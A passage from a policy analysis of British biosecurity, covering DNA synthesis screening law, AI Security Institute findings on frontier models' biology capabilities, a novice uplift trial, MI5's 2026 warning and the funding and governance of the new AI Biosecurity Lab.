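The guidance applies to suppliers operating in the UK, but a British laboratory can buy from anywhere. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit requirement to screen. According to Hovde and colleagues, only one Chinese company had declared that it followed the US government's voluntary framework, although some others belong to an industry consortium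 whose members commit to screening. A British law that covered only British suppliers could therefore push some orders overseas. It would work better if it also covered foreign companies selling to British customers, or required British laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen.

Foreign competition makes it important to design the law carefully, but does not justify going without one. RAND Europe allowed for attackers who try suppliers outside the EU and still found that compulsory screening brought the largest benefit, since it stops casual attempts and forces determined people to try more often. It also found that far more research than expected would have to move abroad before the costs exceeded the benefits, because synthetic DNA is a small part of research budgets. The available evidence favours compulsory screening, provided that the government helps to supply the tools.

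### Rules in the United States and the European Union

When these studies appeared, neither the United States nor the EU had a general legal duty to screen, but both had moved beyond guidance. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), Washington issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. An executive order then made screening a condition of federal research funding, but a second order cancelled those requirements in mid-2025 and left the future of screening uncertain. A newer policy covers federally funded science again, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend it to all other buyers. In the EU, some suppliers screen voluntarily, and the proposed Biotech Act would require all of them to do so, with inspections and penalties. The American approach affects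 suppliers through their government-funded customers, whereas the European proposal would regulate suppliers directly. Either could affect Britain. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market.

### Where the British decision stands

In its July 2026 implementation report, the UK Government said it aimed to decide within 12 months whether the screening guidance should move to a statutory footing, but it did not commit to making that change. It also said it would work with other countries to align their approaches, having already held technical talks with the EU that covered screening.

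A month later, on 13 August, news reports appeared to go much further. *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, opens by stating that the government "is planning to regulate" the use of AI in gene synthesis, but the details it gives are more tentative. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that ministers were looking at new legislation on biological weapons. One option was to amend existing laws to require laboratories making synthetic DNA to verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and universities that hold large collections of genome data.

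The first option would make much of the existing guidance for suppliers legally binding. The second was new and concerns the data used to train AI models more than orders for DNA.

The article does not appear to be based on a formal government announcement. Its only official comment is from a spokesperson, who said the government was "actively weighing at all times what more may be needed" and "not standing still", but did not confirm a bill, a consultation or a date. The article is therefore best read as a credible account of options under discussion, not as evidence that Britain had decided to regulate.

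The implementation report came out in July under Keir Starmer. According to The Star, his successor, Andy Burnham, chose to disband the technology department, which had written the guidance and commissioned the survey. When the Cabinet Office announced the AI Biosecurity Lab in October, it did not mention screening DNA orders. By early December 2026 the government had not published a decision on a statutory footing, so the 2024 guidance remained voluntary. The 12 months that ministers gave themselves end in July 2027.

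## Frontier AI and biological risk after 2023

Screening makes dangerous DNA harder to obtain, but it doesn't limit what a person knows how to do in a laboratory or what an expert can design on a computer, and AI could change both.

### Two routes to risk

A frontier AI model could help somebody with little training by explaining a method, adapting it to the equipment at hand and suggesting why an experiment failed. A student would usually get this help from a supervisor. Specialists call the extra ability a person gains this way "uplift", and measure it against what the same person could have done with other resources, usually the internet. A chatbot that only repeats a public textbook therefore provides no uplift.

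AI-enabled biological tools mostly help people who are already experts. A scientist using a protein-design program must know which protein would be useful, then make and test it. The main worry with these tools is that a skilled team, such as a state weapons programme, could make an attack more harmful, rather than that more people could attempt one.

Safeguards for frontier models and biological tools differ too. A company that runs a frontier model on its own servers can train it to refuse certain requests and can close the accounts of suspicious users. Many biological tools are free to download, and their developers cannot recall downloaded copies. The distinction between the two is becoming less clear, though, because frontier models can increasingly run specialist software for users, which may let beginners use expert tools.

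The 2023 strategy came closer to describing biological AI tools than chatbots. Its main example was AlphaFold, but it presented AlphaFold as a success. The idea that a chatbot might coach a beginner entered British policy separately, a few months later.

### From Bletchley to the AI Security Institute

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The 28 countries and the European Union that signed the Bletchley Declaration said they were especially concerned about frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit, building on a taskforce the government had formed earlier that year. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and included the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons among the risks it should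 focus on.

None of this was a commitment in the 2023 strategy, but the UK Government counted it among the strategy's achievements in July 2025, describing a "standing capability" to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. Officials had also worked with companies to "develop their own thresholds", presumably the capability levels at which a developer promises to take extra precautions.

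### What AISI found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its main public evidence, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls it the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced AI is developing.

The AI Security Institute asked models open-ended biology and chemistry questions and compared their scores with those of people with a PhD or equivalent professional experience. It puts the human baseline at 38% for biology and 48% for chemistry. Models first matched the experts in 2024, and by the time of the institute's report they outscored the experts by up to 60%. If that means 60% more than the biology baseline, the best model scored about 61%. Performance in chemistry was some way behind but "fast catching up".

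A score of 38% does not necessarily make an expert a poor biologist, because the questions ranged beyond any one person's speciality, whereas models are trained on text from many fields. AISI also accepted people with at least four years in biosecurity policy as experts, and some of them may have spent little time in a laboratory. The models outperformed these experts on these questions, which is impressive but does not show that they are better at biology in general.

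Besides asking models questions, AISI tested whether they could write laboratory protocols and work out why an experiment had failed. It found considerable progress in both. Models were increasingly able to support people's work in real time.

According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the models that AISI tested struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, and AISI warned against assuming that a model would perform equally well outside controlled tests. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells, and designing one takes a series of decisions that all have to fit together. The article appeared in October 2026, but the plasmid finding comes from AISI's December 2025 report. Developers have released much stronger models since that report, so the finding is a poor guide to what AI can do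 now. In July 2026 the UK Government promised a second edition of the report within 12 months, with a further assessment of biology.

### Why test scores and laboratory success diverge

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. Researchers set beginners the same laboratory tasks, give a random half access to AI models as well as the internet, and compare how many in each group succeed.

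The research group Active Site ran a trial like this in the summer of 2025 with about 150 novices. Roughly 5% of those with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with 7% of those without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

This falls well short of beating experts by up to 60%, partly because whoever writes a test question has already identified the problem. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful answer. They may also ask the wrong question, distrust good advice or lack the steady hands to follow it.

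Long tasks are also harder to complete because every step must succeed. Someone with a 70% chance of completing each of five independent steps has only about a 17% chance of completing all five. Small improvements at each step therefore matter, since raising the chance from 70% to 80% would nearly double the chance of completing all five, to about 33%.

Active Site's trial is therefore somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it does not settle the question. So few people in either group finished the tasks that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and a determined team might have more time, some training and better models. However, completing the laboratory tasks is still far from making a weapon. AI models can plainly provide useful biological knowledge, but it is much less certain how much of it a beginner can put into practice.

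### How the government's language changed

The two implementation reports came out a year apart, and ministers were considerably more worried in the later one.

| Subject | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "AI-enabled scientific tools" and engineering biology | AI, DNA sequencing and synthesis, and robotic laboratories |
| Strength of the warning | They have "the potential to introduce new risks of misuse" | They "introduce significant biological security risks" |
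| How the harm might arise | Misuse, without further detail | Cheaper and wider access to the skills for high-risk research, with new openings for hostile actors |
| State of policy | Flexible, so as not to hold back innovation and growth | Too slow for the technology, leaving "gaps in oversight" |
| Next step | "Proportionate policy solutions" where engineering biology meets other new technologies | Options for legislation |

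The mention of skills and knowledge brings the 2026 text much closer to the concern about frontier models. But the government attributed the danger to four technologies together, without saying how much it attributed to AI. It also worried that attackers might corrupt the data used to train biological models or tamper with automated laboratory equipment, risks that the 2023 strategy had covered in less detail as "cyberbiosecurity". The government remained optimistic too, and one of its main examples of progress was a vaccine that a Cambridge team had designed entirely with AI.

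British officials presented a paper on AI risks to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The UK Government also announced £115 million to strengthen defences against threats from AI. The money covers both the use of AI to improve biological security and the risks from autonomous AI agents, but ministers did not publish a breakdown.

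### The MI5 warning

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, brought the issue to a much larger audience in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), the misuse of AI that worried him most was that terrorists might use it to make bioweapons, perhaps with pathogens that do not yet exist.

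CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that McCallum also said this had not happened yet. One of his concerns was that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" if governments failed to put effective guardrails around the technology. He was describing a beginner helped by a frontier model, a case the 2023 strategy does not mention. His remark about new pathogens fits biological tools better, since a terrorist would need considerable expertise to create a new pathogen.

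The public evidence behind the warning is thin, though MI5 may well know more than it can publish. Reuters reports that MI5 has caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods, but does not connect any of these cases with biology.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic disclosed five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its Claude models for biological work with potential weapons applications. Anthropic did not claim that any of these users meant harm. The number is hard to interpret because legitimate vaccine research can look similar and nobody knows how many cases the company missed.

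McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which is based at MI5 and draws on AISI and other agencies. It could fill part of the gap left by the Biothreats Radar, which tracks diseases, not AI models. Its analysts can consider a model's capabilities alongside intelligence about who might want to use it.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Eleven days after the speech, the Cabinet Office announced the AI Biosecurity Lab. Its first tasks are to detect emerging threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. It will also work with the medicines regulator on preparing for health emergencies and regulating medicines designed by AI. Its mission includes preventing biological threats, but neither of its first tasks would stop somebody from misusing an AI model, and the Cabinet Office gave it no power over AI developers.

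The Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, whereas AISI is part of government. It will work with UKHSA, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory through a new National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The government plans a scientific advisory committee and hopes to attract philanthropic money. It did not name a director or a minister who would answer for the Lab's work in its announcement, which is odd given the 2023 strategy's emphasis on clear accountability.

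The advertised "up to £300mn" is a mixture of quite different things:

| Contributor | Amount | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Basecamp Research, a British AI and life sciences company | No figure | Its biological AI models and expertise |
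| Google DeepMind | No figure | Research collaboration, and possibly access to its models |

Only the government's third of the funding is clearly cash. Most of the rest is credits for the companies' own products, which probably cost the companies much less to provide than they are worth to customers. The Cabinet Office did not say how many years the funding would cover. It also did not say whether its £100 million came out of the £115 million announced earlier, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

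### Relying on OpenAI and Anthropic

The Lab needs frontier models, and building one would cost far more than £100 million. Trusted access may be more valuable than the credits. Developers restrict their models' answers about dangerous biology, which can also obstruct people working on vaccines or detection. A vetted laboratory could use capabilities that the companies would not offer to the public, so defenders would benefit from the most advanced models first.

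The drawback is that the government will be accepting help from two companies while it decides whether to regulate them. Even without improper pressure, ministers who have advertised £200 million of support may be reluctant to upset those providing it. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

Practical dependence is a more certain problem. If the Lab builds its systems around particular models, switching may be expensive once the credits run out. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so a change of policy in Washington or at either company could interrupt access, perhaps during an outbreak. Basecamp Research and Google DeepMind offer some alternatives, though DeepMind promised only to "look to provide" access to its models.

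The partnership makes sense for a defensive laboratory, as long as others set the rules for its suppliers. The government could make the arrangement safer by publishing its terms, including how long access lasts and when a company may withdraw it. The Lab should also be able to run its most important systems on more than one company's models.

### Whether developers should have a legal duty

No British law specifically requires an AI developer to test a model for biological risk before releasing it, or to hold it back if the results are bad. The Biological Weapons Act applies to AI companies, but Parliament wrote it to punish people who develop weapons, not companies that are careless with a general-purpose product.

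The government has replied that it can reduce the risk through testing and cooperation without obstructing useful research. This is partly convincing, because AISI has studied dozens of systems without a statutory basis and can change its tests far more quickly than Parliament can change a law. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Most large developers sell in Europe, so the Act probably gives British users some protection too.

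But companies can choose not to cooperate. A developer under commercial pressure could shorten its tests or change its own threshold, and a new competitor might never agree to one. The government's case for relying on cooperation also became harder to make after ministers themselves acknowledged gaps in oversight.

In July 2026 the UK Government said it would "scope options to legislate" as soon as parliamentary time allowed, including to "proportionately mitigate dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities". This meant it would study possible legislation, but it did not promise a law. The phrase "AI-enabled biological capabilities" could cover specialist design tools, frontier models that help with biology, or both. Ministers said the purpose was to carry out recommendations in the 2023 strategy, although none of its commitments mentioned AI.

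Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, but by early December 2026 the government had not introduced an AI bill. The options Bloomberg described in August, on DNA suppliers and on partnerships involving genome data, would not place a general duty on frontier developers. The government has published guidance on protecting genomic data and will review whether to make it law, but the guidance concerns the organisations that hold the data.

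In a 2024 paper mentioned by EconoTimes, Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and his co-authors called for US federal oversight of the most concerning biological AI models, including reviews before release. Britain could take a stricter approach by applying the same principle to biological and frontier models that pass a defined level of capability. Small academic tools with no plausible route to serious harm would be exempt. Requiring frontier developers to test for biological risk and share the results with AISI would add little to what the more careful companies already do, but it would also bind companies that would rather not do so.
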